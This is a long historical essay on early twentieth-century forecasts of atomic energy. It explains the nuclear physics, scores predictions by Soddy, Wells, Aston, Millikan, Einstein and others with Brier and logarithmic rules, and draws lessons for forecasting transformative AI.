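# Forecasts of atomic energy from 1900 to 1945 and what they teach about predicting transformative AI

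## What was being forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

In the first half of the twentieth century, "atomic energy" meant energy from the nuclei of atoms, whether released as power or in an explosion. Between the discovery of radioactivity in 1896 and the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, physicists, chemists, novelists and officials made widely differing forecasts about it. An Associated Press story in September 1933 reported both sides. Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, had just called talk of using this energy "moonshine", and the physicist I. I. Rabi and the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind agreed. H. H. Sheldon, who chaired physics at New York University, doubted that physicists had run out of new principles to find, and Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley meant to keep trying. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) places this exchange within four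 decades of similar argument. The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the story.

Writers on artificial intelligence now cite these forecasts, often to argue that nobody can confidently predict when transformative AI will arrive. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, though some authors set a different threshold. How far the forecasts support that argument depends on what each forecaster claimed and what he could have known at the time.

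### The physics

Radioactive elements gave the first sign of atomic energy. Henri Becquerel found in 1896 that uranium gives off radiation without an outside source of energy, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy traced the energy to changes inside the atom. In a 1903 paper quoted in Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, they argued that all atoms probably store such energy, including those that are not radioactive.

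Burning coal rearranges the outer electrons of atoms and releases a few electron volts per atom (the electron volt is a unit of energy used for atoms and particles). A radioactive atom releases several million when its nucleus decays, about a million times as much. The nucleus releases more because it is some 10,000 times narrower than the atom, and the forces between its particles are far stronger than those that hold atoms together in a molecule.

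Physicists could measure nuclear energy by weighing nuclei. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its separate protons and neutrons would, and the missing mass, times the square of the speed of light, equals the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. Henry Smyth's official history of the American bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), works through the mass calculation for a 1932 experiment in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium. Each lithium nucleus that took in a proton broke into two helium nuclei. The total mass was 8.0241 units before the reaction and 8.0056 after. The lost 0.0185 units correspond to about 17 million electron volts, which matched the energy of the helium nuclei as they flew off. Medium-weight nuclei are the most tightly bound, so joining very light nuclei or splitting very heavy ones releases energy.

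Physicists therefore knew by 1932 that atomic nuclei stored energy, but releasing it was difficult. Protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, so nearly all the protons in a beam miss. In 1936 Rutherford put the success rate at about one in a hundred million. Even with protons of 20,000 electron volts, the lower of two energies he mentioned, an experimenter would put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as came out.

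James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in February 1932 offered a way round the repulsion, because a neutron has no charge. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome then found that slow neutrons work better than fast ones, so the projectile needed hardly any energy. But experimenters still had to make the neutrons, either with a particle beam, which brought back the old losses, or with radium, which was scarce.

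They lacked a chain reaction, a process in which each nuclear reaction sets off at least one more. Smyth compares it to lighting a fire, where the match only has to ignite the first bit of fuel because burning fuel heats the fuel beside it. Neutrons could spread a nuclear reaction in the same way if some nucleus released two or more neutrons after absorbing one.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered such a nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission, and estimated that each split released about 200 million electron volts. By April 1939 experimenters in Paris and New York had found that each fission also releases neutrons, about 2.5 on average by modern measurements. If two of them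 split further nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and some eighty doublings would use up a kilogram of uranium.

Whether the doubling starts depends on how many neutrons are lost without splitting a nucleus. Some escape through the surface of the uranium. A larger lump has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share, so the reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium, called the critical mass, to sustain itself. Other neutrons hit impurities or uranium nuclei that absorb them without splitting.

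That last loss is why the difference between the two main kinds of uranium matters. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Slow neutrons split uranium-235, while uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons of intermediate speed without splitting. A reactor can run on natural uranium if a material such as graphite slows the neutrons before the uranium-238 absorbs them. A bomb has to react before it blows itself apart, which takes fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235. Separating the uranium-235 is very hard because the two kinds are chemically identical. A bomb can also be made from plutonium. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium after absorbing a neutron, and chemists can separate the two.

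### The milestones

Linda Hall Library's *The Atomic Age* dates most of the events against which the forecasts can be judged.

| Date | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
| February 1932 | Chadwick announces the neutron |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find the evidence of fission (published January 1939) |
| 2 December 1942 | First reactor, Chicago Pile-1 |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
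| 6 August 1945 | Bombing of Hiroshima |
| 1948 | A toy steam engine on the Oak Ridge reactor lights one small bulb |
| 20 December 1951 | First usable electricity, from Experimental Breeder Reactor-I in Idaho |
| 26 or 27 June 1954 | Obninsk, near Moscow, supplies a grid with 5 megawatts |
| 27 August 1956 | Calder Hall, in England, supplies a grid (official opening 17 October) |

The wartime dates are firm, but the dates for electricity depend on what counts. ORNL, the national laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, claims the first nuclear electricity based on the toy engine, which its own operators regarded as something of a stunt. The Idaho reactor lit four 200-watt bulbs, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Experimental Breeder Reactor-I museum will be open to the public* (2020) treats that as the first proof that a reactor could make usable power. For Obninsk, IAEA's *From Obninsk Beyond*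 gives 26 June and RFE/RL's *Seeds Of Chernobyl* gives 27 June. The British government's *60 years since the day that changed the nuclear industry* (2016) calls Calder Hall the first full-scale nuclear power station and dates it from the Queen's visit in October, though the European Nuclear Society says it was connected to the grid in August. A forecast of electricity from atoms by 1950 would be correct only if the toy engine counts, since every other electricity date in the table is later.

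### Possible, workable, and when

"Will atoms ever yield useful energy?" combines three questions: whether the laws of nature allow it, whether anyone can make it work at a price somebody will pay, and by what date.

People gave different answers to these questions, sometimes in a single sentence. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that control of atomic energy would inevitably come, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. In 1938 H. C. Dickinson, who ran the Heat and Power Division of the US National Bureau of Standards, called it "possible, but unattainable practically". Sheldon and Rutherford also disagreed less in 1933 than it seemed, because Sheldon was talking about principles that nobody had found yet and Rutherford about the means available at the time.

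Even after the discovery of fission, these remained separate questions. By Smyth's account, physicists in mid-1940 could see that a chain reaction was possible in principle but could not yet tell whether anyone would ever achieve one. In the chapter *Statement Of The Problem*, he compares the gap between a controlled chain reaction and its large-scale use to the gap between discovering fire and building a steam locomotive. The actual gap was under three years for the bomb and nine years for the reactor-powered light bulbs in Idaho.

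The separation also matters for probabilities, because the chance of success by some date is the product of three terms. Two people can agree on that chance but disagree about the terms, and a single discovery can then make their forecasts diverge. Suppose one physicist gives 90 percent that a release of energy is possible, 50 percent that it can be made to work if it is possible, and 20 percent that this happens within ten years if it can be made to work. The product is 9 percent. A colleague who gives 10, 90 and 100 percent also arrives at 9 percent. Once the discovery of fission removes any doubt about possibility, the first physicist should move to 10 percent and the colleague to 90 percent.

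### Calibration and the two scores

Suppose three people forecast the chance of rain for each of ten days, and it rains on two of those days. Anna says 20 percent every day. Ben says 50 percent every day. Clara says 99.9 percent on one day and 0.1 percent on the other nine. It rains on the day she gave 99.9 percent and on one of the other nine.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Anna is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on two of the ten days to which she gave a 20 percent chance of rain. Clara is not, since it rained on one in nine of the days to which she gave a chance of one in a thousand. Professionals can be badly calibrated too. The meteorologist Glenn Brier checked 85 real forecasts and found that it rained after only about half of those that gave rain a chance of 80 percent or more. He reported this in *Verification of Forecasts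 Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which also introduced the Brier score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. If Anna gives rain a probability of 0.2, she scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, on a rainy day and 0.04 on a dry one. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, though some authors flip the sign so that lower is better.

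| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna (20 percent daily) | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Ben (50 percent daily) | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Clara (near-certain daily) | 0.10 | −0.69 |

Clara wins by a wide margin on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score she ties with Ben, who knew nothing, because her one bad miss carries a penalty of 6.9. If she had said zero instead of 0.1 percent, the penalty would have been infinite. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that this happens whenever an event occurs to which a forecaster gave no chance. This matters for atomic energy because several eminent people came close to saying zero.

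Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If Anna thinks the chance of rain is 20 percent, she expects a Brier score of 0.16 from saying so and 0.20 from rounding down to "no rain". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove the general result and note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is. Choosing between the two scores therefore partly means deciding how severely to penalize misplaced certainty.

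A single forecast can be scored, but it cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines calibration by comparing each stated probability with the average outcome across all the times the forecaster stated it. If the forecaster stated it only once, that average is 0 or 1, so any forecast other than 0 or 100 percent looks miscalibrated. Chance still has a large effect with ten forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 10 percent chance, none will happen about 35 percent of the time, and two or more will happen about 26 percent of the time.

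We can still compare two forecasters using one outcome. If an event happens, a person who gave it a 10 percent chance does 2.3 points better on the logarithmic score than a person who gave it 1 percent. Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to. Ten physicists who all doubted atomic energy in the 1930s were forecasting the same event from much the same evidence, so their forecasts are closer to one test than to ten.

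### Forecasts that state no probability

Almost nobody who made forecasts about atomic energy before 1939 gave odds. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found a similar problem in old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Most were too vague to judge, gave no degree of confidence, or had no baseline to compare them with. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate "reliable" meant. He also noticed that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to cite a few old predictions that look prescient, while people who think it is hopeless cite a few that failed badly. The famous quotations about the atom reach modern readers through the same sort of selection.

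The remedy is to use the forecaster's own words to establish what event they predicted, by when and how firmly, before looking at what happened.

A forecast should be scored against the event the forecaster had in mind, including any conditions they attached. For example, a claim about bombarding atoms with protons shouldn't be scored against results with neutrons, and a denial qualified by "with present methods" doesn't rule out success with later ones.

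The horizon is harder to score when a forecast has no date, because no amount of waiting can refute "it will happen one day" or confirm "it will never happen." When the research group Arb scored old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for the blog Cold Takes, most had no clear date, and Arb generally filled in an average one. That makes scoring possible, but it holds the writers to dates they never gave. It is better to use a horizon suggested by the context, such as a speaker's lifetime or a war, and to leave the timing unscored if there is none.

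Muehlhauser warns that people use "possibly" and "likely" for very different degrees of confidence, so a range of probabilities is safer than a single number. A flat denial can reasonably be read as 1 to 5 percent, "unlikely" or "not promising" as 5 to 25 percent, and "certainly" or "inevitably" as 95 to 99 percent. "May" could mean almost anything, so it is best not to assign it a range. If the event then happens, the flat denial gets a Brier score between 0.90 and 0.98 and a logarithmic score between −3.0 and −4.6. These ranges are a matter of judgement, and a verdict that changes from one end of a range to the other is too weak to rely on. Reading a denial as 1 percent rather than zero is also lenient, since a literal "never" would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

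## Those who expected atomic energy, 1902 to 1931: Soddy, Wells, Aston, Vernadsky and others

Frederick Soddy, who worked with Rutherford to explain radioactivity, had better grounds than almost anyone for expecting atomic energy. From 1903, when he was 25, he presented the new science to the public in articles, lectures and books. That year he called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" and said it might need only a suitable detonator to set it off. In a 1904 lecture to British army engineers, quoted in Today in Science History's *Atomic Energy Quotes*, he warned that anyone who learned to control the release of this energy could destroy the earth.

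*From Alchemy to Atomic War* (Sclove 1989) shows that Soddy kept changing his view of how soon this might happen. In 1906 he wrote that science had "the prize in full view" and that only the familiar work of imitating nature and improving on it remained. He was much more cautious in *The Interpretation of Radium*, based on his 1908 Glasgow lectures. He still thought chemists would almost certainly learn to break down and build up elements one day, but wrote that they had "no hint of how even to begin the quest" and that success was no doubt far off.

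Soddy came closest to giving a date in a talk to the Independent Labour Party in Aberdeen in November 1915. He said that the energy was there but that people did "not yet" know how to release it. Finding out might take many years, possibly even centuries. He thought it unlikely but not impossible that someone would find the answer almost at once, and he was sure that someone eventually would. The first reactor ran 27 years later. A reviewer in The Spectator (1920) quoted his words about an immediate discovery but left out the ones about centuries, and hoped for success within a hundred years.

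Soddy had two good reasons for his confidence. Radium was already releasing atomic energy, so the laws of nature clearly allowed it, and a faster version of the same process seemed the best explanation of what keeps the stars hot. He also had a bad reason. According to Sclove, an alchemists' symbol of a serpent eating its tail led him to suspect that a forgotten civilization had mastered atomic energy and ruined itself through some mistake.

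Soddy had no way of releasing atomic energy on demand. In *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future* (1912), he argued that heavy elements give off energy as they turn into lighter ones, so the obvious plan was to make uranium or radium decay faster. But nothing anyone had tried changed the rate of decay. Badash and colleagues report that in talks he gave after returning to England in 1903, Soddy also pointed out that radioactivity differs from an ordinary explosive because the break-up of one atom does not set off another in what would later be called a chain reaction.

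In 1915 Soddy said that the problem of atomic energy would be solved when chemists could turn one element into another at will, and not before. In 1919 Rutherford reported turning nitrogen into other elements, a few atoms at a time, but he got no useful energy from it. Soddy was right that transmutation was necessary, but it was far from sufficient.

### The dates in Wells's novel

Wells (1914) gave dates in *The World Set Free*. He dedicated the novel to Soddy's *Interpretation of Radium*, and Sclove finds several passages that follow Soddy nearly word for word. A professor in Edinburgh holds up a bottle containing fourteen ounces of uranium and tells his audience that it stores as much energy as 160 tons of coal. "We cannot pick that lock at present", he says, but he promises that people will. In the novel, a chemist named Holsten succeeds in 1933 by making a speck of bismuth disintegrate.

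| Event in the novel | Wells's date | Nearest real events | Wells's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holsten releases atomic energy | 1933 | Cockcroft and Walton split lithium (1932); discovery of fission (December 1938); first reactor (December 1942) | 1 year late to 9 years early |
| First industrial engine, soon used in power stations | 1953 | First usable electricity (December 1951); Obninsk supplies a grid (June 1954) | 2 years late to 1 year early |
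| Atomic bombs fall on Paris and Berlin | 1956 or soon after | Hiroshima (August 1945) | At least 11 years late |

The last row is uncertain because Wells was inconsistent. His 1921 preface puts the war in 1956, but in the story a financial crash happens that year and the war comes some time later.

Wells's date of 1953 for the first atomic engine was close, but he greatly overestimated what the engine would do. In his novel, by the autumn of 1954 atomic engines are replacing steam and petrol all over the world, a car runs 37 miles for a penny, and the waste product is gold. The real reactors in Idaho and at Obninsk came nowhere near that. Wells also got the order wrong by putting engines before bombs, when the bombs came first. He wasn't very careful with his dates either, since at one point French factories turn out thirty thousand atomic aeroplanes in 1943, ten years before the first engine.

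Scientific American's review *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (May 1914) traces Wells's bomb to Soddy's book and to the idea of making radioactive decay happen with explosive speed. Wells added a kind of chain reaction, which radioactivity lacks. His bomb is a ball of an invented element, Carolinum, coated with a substance he calls the "inducive". When air reaches the coating, the outer layer of Carolinum starts to disintegrate and releases fresh inducive, which attacks the next layer.

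The rest of the physics is wrong. Carolinum releases half its remaining energy every seventeen days, so the bomb burns for weeks or longer, whereas a fission bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. Still, at least one physicist took the novel seriously. Cartwright (2024), in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*, recounts that Leo Szilard had recently read it when he thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933.

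The dates in Wells's novel deserve little credit as forecasts. In the 1921 preface he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that real war aeroplanes had arrived about twenty years before he had once forecast. He suspected that he dated things late to avoid shocking sceptical readers, and partly as a hedge. He had also delayed the war in this book to give his chemist, Holsten, time to make the discovery. As for atomic energy, he thought that 1956, "or for that matter 2056", might be none too late. Since he would have accepted either year, he was not forecasting 1956, and the match between Holsten's discovery in 1933 and the physics of the early 1930s is a coincidence.

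Wells did give a reason for the twenty years between Holsten's discovery and the first engine. He wrote that radio waves had been known for twenty years before Marconi made them useful, and he expected atomic energy to take about as long. Fission actually produced its first usable electricity thirteen years after its discovery, and first supplied a grid two and a half years after that. Wells's use of the precedent was reasonable, though his forecast was somewhat too slow.

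Karel Čapek also chose a date. His novel *The Absolute at Large* (1922) is set in 1943, when atomic power is commonplace. The first reactor ran in December 1942, so Čapek came closer to the real date than Wells did. Nobody cites him as a forecaster, however, and the power plants in his novel also give off a divine substance that works miracles.

### From radium to hydrogen

Many scientists at the time spoke of atomic energy in conditional terms. In his presidential address to the British Association in 1911, the chemist William Ramsay said that radium would be an "undreamt-of explosive" if it gave up its energy as fast as gun-cotton does, but that there was too little radium for this to matter much. He added that if ordinary elements also decayed and someone found a catalyst to speed up the decay, "the whole future of our race would be altered". Ramsay never said how likely either condition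 was, so his statement can't be scored as a forecast.

The physicist Oliver Lodge was more hopeful in 1919. Like Rutherford and Soddy, he believed that all matter contains this energy, and he looked forward to a fuel without ash, dirt or smoke. He expected occasional explosions when the energy came out too fast, but thought the benefits would outweigh them. He did not specify a method or a date.

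Francis Aston at Cambridge built an instrument that could weigh atoms very accurately, and he found that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium and releasing the lost mass as energy. In 1922 Aston used the same idea to estimate the energy available on earth, telling the British Association that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

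His arithmetic was right. A pint of water contains about 63 grams of hydrogen. If all of it turned into helium, about 0.8 percent of its mass, or half a gram, would disappear. Multiplying that by the square of the speed of light gives roughly 45 trillion joules, which the ship's engines, at about 70,000 horsepower, would take ten days to produce.

Aston's confidence seems to have grown. In 1922 he said that releasing atomic energy "may well be" the greatest achievement of the human race, and in his Nobel lecture that December he discussed what would follow if a future researcher found a way to do it. In a 1936 lecture quoted by Today in Science History, he had "no doubt" that people would one day release and control this energy, and could only hope that they would not use it exclusively to blow up their neighbours. "No doubt" can be read as a probability of at least 95 percent, but Aston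 still gave no date.

By 1930 politicians had heard of the hydrogen calculation. The Earl of Birkenhead, a lawyer and former cabinet minister, gave a rare explicit deadline in *The World in 2030* (1930). He wrote that, in the "best scientific opinion", physicists would solve the problem of limitless cheap power before 2030. He reckoned that a pound of water held ten million horsepower-hours of energy, compared with about one in a pound of coal.

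A year later, in *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), Winston Churchill used a very similar figure, writing that the hydrogen in a pound of water, turned into helium, would run a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. In an earlier essay, quoted by the International Churchill Society (2016), he had wondered whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might destroy a block of buildings. He was more definite in 1931, reporting that "high authorities" had told him new sources of power would "surely" be discovered. He wrote that scientists agreed the energy existed but lacked "the match to set the bonfire alight". He gave no date for the discovery, but his title and his remarks about the next fifty years suggest a horizon of about 1981.

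Both men made scientific opinion sound more united than it was. Robert Millikan, head of the California Institute of Technology, was attacking Soddy for raising such expectations, and the inventor Nikola Tesla told the *New York Times* in July 1931 that he had preached against the "illusionary" idea for twenty-five years. By contrast, according to Today in Science History, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote to Henry Ford in May 1931 and gave the release of atomic energy as an example of a scientific problem whose solution should matter to industry. Compton later directed the wartime laboratory that built the first reactor.

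Hydrogen turned out to be the harder route to atomic energy. Its nuclei repel each other, and fusing them takes temperatures of millions of degrees, which nobody could produce on a useful scale before fission bombs existed. The United States used a fission bomb to set off its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The match that Churchill thought was missing was therefore found within his fifty years, but only after physicists had released atomic energy by fission. The bomb's fuel was heavy hydrogen, because the ordinary hydrogen in Aston's pint of water fuses far too slowly.

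### Haldane's order and Vernadsky's range

In 1924 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that existing methods of bombarding nuclei were inadequate and that people would eventually get usable energy from atoms, but only after they had travelled to the moon. This is easier to score than most undated forecasts because it gives the order of two events instead of saying "soon" or "far off". Haldane got the order wrong, as the bomb came 24 years before the moon landing of July 1969 and the Obninsk nuclear power plant came 15 years before it. He may not have thought very hard about the order, since he was defending chemical weapons and brought up atomic energy mainly for contrast.

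Vladimir Vernadsky made the forecast that has held up best. In 1922 he wrote that atomic energy would inevitably come, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. This is an early example of what forecasters now call a broad distribution, with probability spread from very soon to very late. Soddy had said nearly the same in 1915, at greater length and with more doubt that atomic energy would come soon. Vernadsky leaned towards an earlier date, writing in the same passage that "the time is not far away".

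A forecast this wide can still be scored, but the score depends on how he would have spread the probability, which he did not say. If he thought every year from 1922 to 2042 equally likely, he gave a 19 percent chance to a release by the end of 1945, for a logarithmic score of −1.65. If he instead thought the wait was equally likely to be 5 to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 or 80 to 160, the chance was about 44 percent and the score −0.82. The second version seems closer to his words because it puts more weight on the early years.

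Either version scores much better than a flat denial, which gets −3.0 at best, but would have been of little use to a government deciding in 1922 whether to prepare. Vernadsky did draw one practical conclusion, that scientists should already consider themselves responsible for the consequences of their discoveries, and it made sense whether atomic energy was ten years away or a hundred.

### Direction, date and reason

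A forecaster can be right that something will happen but wrong about when or why, and the optimists did much better on some of these questions than on others.

| Forecaster | Would it happen? | Date | Reason or route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soddy, 1903 to 1915 | Right | Almost at once to centuries; correct but very wide | Right about energy from heavy elements, wrong about faster decay |
| Ramsay, 1911 | Conditional only | None | A catalyst for decay; wrong |
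| Wells, 1914 | Right | Engine close, bomb late; he disowned the precision | Faster decay wrong, self-spreading reaction right |
| Lodge, 1919 | Right | None | Size of the store; no route |
| Aston, 1922 | Right, though firm only by 1936 | None | Hydrogen; not the first route to work |
| Vernadsky, 1922 | Right | Soon to over a century; correct but very wide | No route |
| Haldane, 1924 | Right | After moon travel; wrong | Right that existing methods were inadequate |
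| Birkenhead, 1930 | Right about release; limitless cheap power has not arrived | Before 2030 | Energy in water; not the first route to work |
| Churchill, 1931 | Right | Within about fifty years; correct | Hydrogen; not the first route to work |

The second column is less impressive than it looks. Waiting can never refute a forecast with no date, so a list of undated optimistic forecasts will tend to look good if the predicted event ever happens. The dates are a better test, but the only narrow ones came from Wells, a novelist who said he would accept a century's delay.

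The optimists' main argument was the size of the energy store. Soddy compared the energy in a pound of radioactive material to that in 150 tons of coal, and Churchill calculated that the energy in 50,000 tons of water could move Ireland to the middle of the Atlantic. Radium and the stars showed that nature could release such energy, so there was good reason to take the possibility seriously. But the size of the store was a poor guide to whether people could release it, because the same argument supports things that have never been done. Lodge and Wells applied it to all matter, though medium-weight nuclei such as iron have no such energy to release. Churchill also wrote that making the electrons in hydrogen combine with the nuclei would release 120 times as much energy as turning the hydrogen into helium, which nobody has found a way to do in the 95 years since.

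None of these forecasts included splitting heavy nuclei, the method that eventually worked. Badash and colleagues found no sign that anyone speculated about it in these decades, even though atomic weights were known well enough by the end of the period to show that it would release energy.

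## Physicists who ruled it out, 1927 to 1938: Millikan, Einstein, Eddington and Bohr

Robert Millikan, who had won the 1923 Nobel Prize in Physics, based the most careful argument against atomic energy on the same atomic weights that could have pointed to fission. He presented it in New York on 4 September 1928, while accepting a medal from the Society of Chemical Industry. He was partly answering people who feared that scientists would blow up the world. According to Badash and colleagues, the Bishop of Ripon had jokingly proposed a year earlier that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years, and nobody reacted with more hostility than Millikan.

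### Millikan's argument

In *Available Energy*, Millikan (1928) combined Einstein's equation E = mc² with Francis Aston's measurements of atomic weights, which by 1927 formed a smooth curve. The curve shows the mass of each kind of atom divided by the number of particles in its nucleus. Physicists now usually draw it the other way up, as the binding-energy curve, which shows the energy per particle needed to pull the nucleus apart.

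| Atom | Mass per nuclear particle (modern values) |
| --- | --- |
| Hydrogen-1 | 1.0078 |
| Helium-4 | 1.0007 |
| Iron-56 | 0.9988 |
| Tin-119 (half the weight of uranium) | 0.9992 |
| Uranium-238 | 1.0002 |

The figures for iron and uranium come from HackerNoon's *The Story of Nuclear Energy, Volume 2 of 3*, a reprint of a booklet by Isaac Asimov. A reaction releases energy if it moves particles to a lower value in the table, and iron already has the lowest value.

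Millikan reasoned as follows:

1. An atom that breaks up by ejecting an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) releases energy only if it is very heavy. Below an atomic weight of about 100, the process uses up energy.
2. More than 99 percent of matter consists of atoms lighter than that.
3. The radioactive elements, which do release energy, are too rare to matter.
4. Building heavier elements out of the hydrogen in the oceans would release practically unlimited energy, but this happens only in the space between the stars.
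5. People will therefore still get all their light, warmth and power from the sun in a billion years.

Millikan was right that most ordinary matter can release no energy by breaking apart. Helium is higher in the table than iron or tin, so a medium-weight nucleus must absorb energy to eject an alpha particle. He admitted that physicists had "sometimes incautiously stated" the opposite.

Millikan was also right that natural radioactive decay would never supply much energy. A million tons of uranium, together with the radioactive elements it turns into, gives off about 100 kilowatts of heat, roughly the output of a car engine. He thought the energy from disintegrating atoms might keep "the corner peanut and popcorn man" going in some of the larger towns, which was a fair estimate for natural decay.

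But Millikan had considered only one way for a heavy nucleus to break up. Uranium-238 releases about 4 million electron volts when it ejects an alpha particle. If it split into two halves instead, the average mass of its protons and neutrons would fall by about 0.0010 mass units. Across all 238 of them, that comes to 0.24 mass units, or a little over 200 million electron volts. Millikan could have made a rough version of this calculation from Aston's curve. He did not, yet he applied his conclusion to the disintegration of "radioactive, or any other, atoms".

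Rarity also mattered less than he assumed. Badash and colleagues point out that even one percent of the earth's crust is a very large amount of material. Uranium makes up only a few parts per million of the crust, but it is more common than silver. Splitting every atom in a ton of it would release as much energy as burning about three million tons of coal.

Millikan spent much of the address on fusion, although Badash and colleagues also write that he ignored it. His objection came from cosmic rays, the penetrating radiation that reaches the earth from space. He and G. H. Cameron had found three bands of these rays. They calculated how quickly water would absorb the rays if they were produced by hydrogen turning, in a single step, into helium, oxygen or silicon. The predicted rates were 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04 per metre, and the measured rates were 0.35, 0.08 and 0.04. Their paper *The origin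 of the cosmic rays* attributed about 80 percent of the rays to the formation of helium.

The rays were as strong at midnight as at noon, so they did not come from the sun. Millikan concluded that atoms form only in places that are almost empty and close to absolute zero, and that there was "not even a remote likelihood" of people ever tapping this source.

The match between the numbers was a coincidence. Cosmic rays are mostly fast protons and other nuclei, and have nothing to do with the birth of atoms. Time magazine called Millikan's conclusion "disputed" in its report on the work. His reasoning also had a gap that he could have noticed in 1928. He accepted that stars might be annihilating matter in their interiors, and explained that nobody detects the resulting rays because the star absorbs them. A star would also absorb the rays from fusion in its interior, so the lack of cosmic rays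 from the sun was no evidence against fusion there.

Millikan repeated his conclusion in *Scribner's Magazine* in 1930, writing that the creator had put "some fool-proof elements into his handiwork". A shorter denial now circulates under his name. GreenBiz's *Quote for Sept. 23, 2010* (2010) gives it as "There is no likelihood man can ever tap the power of the atom" and dates it to 1923, the year he won the Nobel Prize. It looks like a loose version of his 1928 sentence about fusion. He also dismissed the other route, so the misquotation is not unfair to him.

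### What Einstein said

Einstein's denial is more famous than Millikan's, but he gave much less argument for it. On 28 December 1934, before a lecture in Pittsburgh on the equivalence of mass and energy, reporters asked him whether anyone could put it to use. Topper and Vincent (2007), in *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence*, reproduce his answer from the *Literary Digest* of 12 January 1935. He said he was no prophet, but felt "absolutely (or at least nearly) sure" that converting matter into energy for practical purposes would not be possible. He explained that it took a lot of energy to get any out, "and the rest is lost", and compared it to shooting birds in the dark where there are only a few birds.

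The next day's *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* carried the front-page headline "Atom energy hope is spiked by Einstein". Newspapers abroad reported Einstein's answer differently. In New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Einstein's Theory* (1935) kept the bird comparison but quoted him as saying "I feel it is impossible", without the "nearly". The Hongkong Telegraph's *Einstein Makes It Clear* (1935) applied the comparison to prediction. Einstein probably did say "nearly", since *On This Day*, an account by the Pittsburgh television station WPXI, has almost the same words: "absolutely sure – well, nearly sure".

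The comparison with birds describes a beam of particles that nearly all miss, an objection Rutherford had made the year before. The objection does not apply to a reaction in which each hit produces new projectiles.

In July 1920, after Rutherford had broken up nitrogen atoms with alpha particles, Einstein (1920), in *On New Sources of Energy*, told the *Berliner Tageblatt* that it was "not at all unlikely" that tremendous new sources of energy could be found. He stressed that no known facts directly supported the idea, but said that progress might be rapid if the rays released in these collisions could break up further atoms.

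Another denial attributed to Einstein is usually dated 1932. Kowalski, in *Two quotes for students*, quotes it as "There is not the slightest indication that nuclear energy will ever be obtainable", because the atom would have to be "shattered at will". The words seem to come from a conversation with the writer Alexander Moszkowski on 29 March 1920. In Moszkowski's *Conversations with Einstein* (1921), Einstein says that "at present" he sees "not the slightest indication" of when people could get this energy, or even of whether they ever could.

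The popular version is therefore misdated by twelve years, and it omits "at present". It also omits that Einstein softened his opinion a few months later, according to Moszkowski, when he learned of Rutherford's experiment. Even the original wording may not be exact. Einstein later complained in a letter about having casual talk "pinned down" word for word and then having to answer for it.

Einstein thought atomic energy almost impossible in March 1920, "not at all unlikely" that July, and nearly certain to fail in 1934. Quoting only one of these makes his view seem more settled than it was.

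### Eddington, Bohr and Dickinson

Arthur Eddington also became more doubtful. When he proposed in 1920 that stars run on hydrogen, he spoke of "our dream of controlling this latent power" for the well-being of the human race "or its suicide", according to the notes to Einstein Papers' *New Sources of Energy*. By 1935, in *New Pathways in Science*, he thought practical use could not be "more than a dream for idle moments". He still found the prospect ominous, since unlimited energy would also mean unlimited power for war.

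Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, spoke to the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences in January 1936 about what happens when a particle enters a nucleus. He said the particle quickly shares its energy with all the others, so the collision rarely has a dramatic effect. A far more violent impact than any machine could produce might knock out several particles at once, or even cause "an explosion of the whole nucleus". Bohr did not think this would help anyone obtain useful energy, and he said that goal seemed to become "remoter" as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced.

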